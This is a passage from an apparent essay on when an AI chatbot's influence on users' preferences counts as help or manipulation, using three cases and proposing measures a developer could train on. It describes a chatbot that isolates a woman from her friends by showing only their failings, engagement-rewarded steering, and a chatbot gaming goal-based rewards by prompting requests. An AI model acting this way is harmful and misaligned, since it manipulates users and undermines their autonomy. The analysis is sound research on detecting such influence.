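- A man believes that his colleagues despise him and asks a therapy chatbot for help with his anxiety. It suggests that he write down what actually happens when he sits with them at lunch. After three weeks he gives up the belief.
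- A woman asks a chatbot for advice after a quarrel with a friend. It keeps returning to her friends' failings, and within a year she prefers its company to theirs.

| Test | Maths student | Therapy client | Woman who prefers the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could inspect the reasons | Yes, by solving problems | Yes, in his own notes | Only some, because the chatbot selected them |
| Knew what the system was doing | Yes | Yes | No |
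| Could stop or turn back | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it gets harder as friends drift away |
| Sought the change | Not at first | Sought relief, not this particular belief | No |
| Approves afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Later approval doesn't separate the cases. Sorting them by whether the person sought the change would group the student with the woman, although most people would be pleased for the student. The strongest evidence for the student's change is that she can test it herself whenever she picks up a problem. If she only enjoyed collecting points in the app, she would probably lose interest when the points stopped, and it would be wrong to say that she had come to enjoy maths.

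Whether the therapy client was helped or manipulated depends on whether the method could have led to a different answer. If his notes had shown that his colleagues really did mock him, a good therapist would have helped him complain or find another job, and talking him out of the belief would have harmed him. A chatbot that only reassured him every evening until he stopped mentioning his colleagues could have produced the same change whether or not the belief was true. Those conversations would look kind, and he might rate them just as highly.

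Coming to prefer a chatbot to one's friends is not always bad either. If the woman's friends belittled her and the chatbot helped her notice it, she might be right to see less of them. This case is worse because the chatbot gave her only one side, and because she had asked for help with a single quarrel. The chatbot could have asked what her friend would say about the quarrel, and answering might have changed or strengthened her view of the friend.

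### What a training process could observe

Some of these tests use information that a developer already has. A second model could read a conversation and score whether the chatbot gave reasons, mentioned evidence on the other side and kept to what the user had asked about. That score is available immediately, so it would suit a short horizon. The second model can't detect what the chatbot left out about the woman's friends unless she mentioned it earlier, but it can detect when a whole conversation contains nothing in their favour.

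It is harder to judge from a transcript whether a chatbot influences people openly. A chatbot rewarded for return visits may steer people without being instructed to, in which case its replies contain no hidden plan for a judge model to find. But the developer knows what the training rewarded, and could tell a randomly chosen half of users that the chatbot had learned from how often people came back, then compare how the two groups' preferences changed. If the chatbot's effect on preferences largely disappeared among the informed users, it probably depended on users not knowing about the training.

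A developer could find out whether people sought a change by asking them at the start what they hoped would be different in six months. The man in the second case might have written that he wanted to feel less anxious at work. A judge could later compare the result with what he wrote.

Evidence of whether people can reverse a change in their preferences is found mainly outside the product. A developer could pause access for some volunteers and ask them a few weeks later whether they had seen their friends and whether they wanted the chatbot back. The answers would arrive too late and from too few people to be used to reward individual replies, but they could show that one version of a chatbot leaves people less able to reverse such changes than another.

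Unambiguous desirability is the hardest condition to check, because it depends on what a user would think after changes that may never happen. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from other users. If many different people use the system, some will already have the preferences that a given user might acquire, and their judgements could stand in for hers. This assumes that people in the same state of mind would judge alike and change in the same ways, and that the developer can tell which state someone is in. A woman who has already given up her friends for a chatbot can say what she thinks of that change, but she can't say whether another woman, with different friends, would come to think the same.

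Rewarding a chatbot on any of these measures could also change its behaviour in unwanted ways. If users' requests count as evidence that they sought a change, the chatbot could get more reward by prompting those requests, perhaps by asking a lonely user whether she would like to depend less on other people. Counting only the goals that users wrote down before their first conversation would prevent this, but it would also ignore goals they discovered later, such as the student's wish to learn more maths, and so bring back some of the lock-in that affected Charlie. A developer could let users revise their goals at fixed times, away from the chatbot, though by then it may already have influenced what they write.
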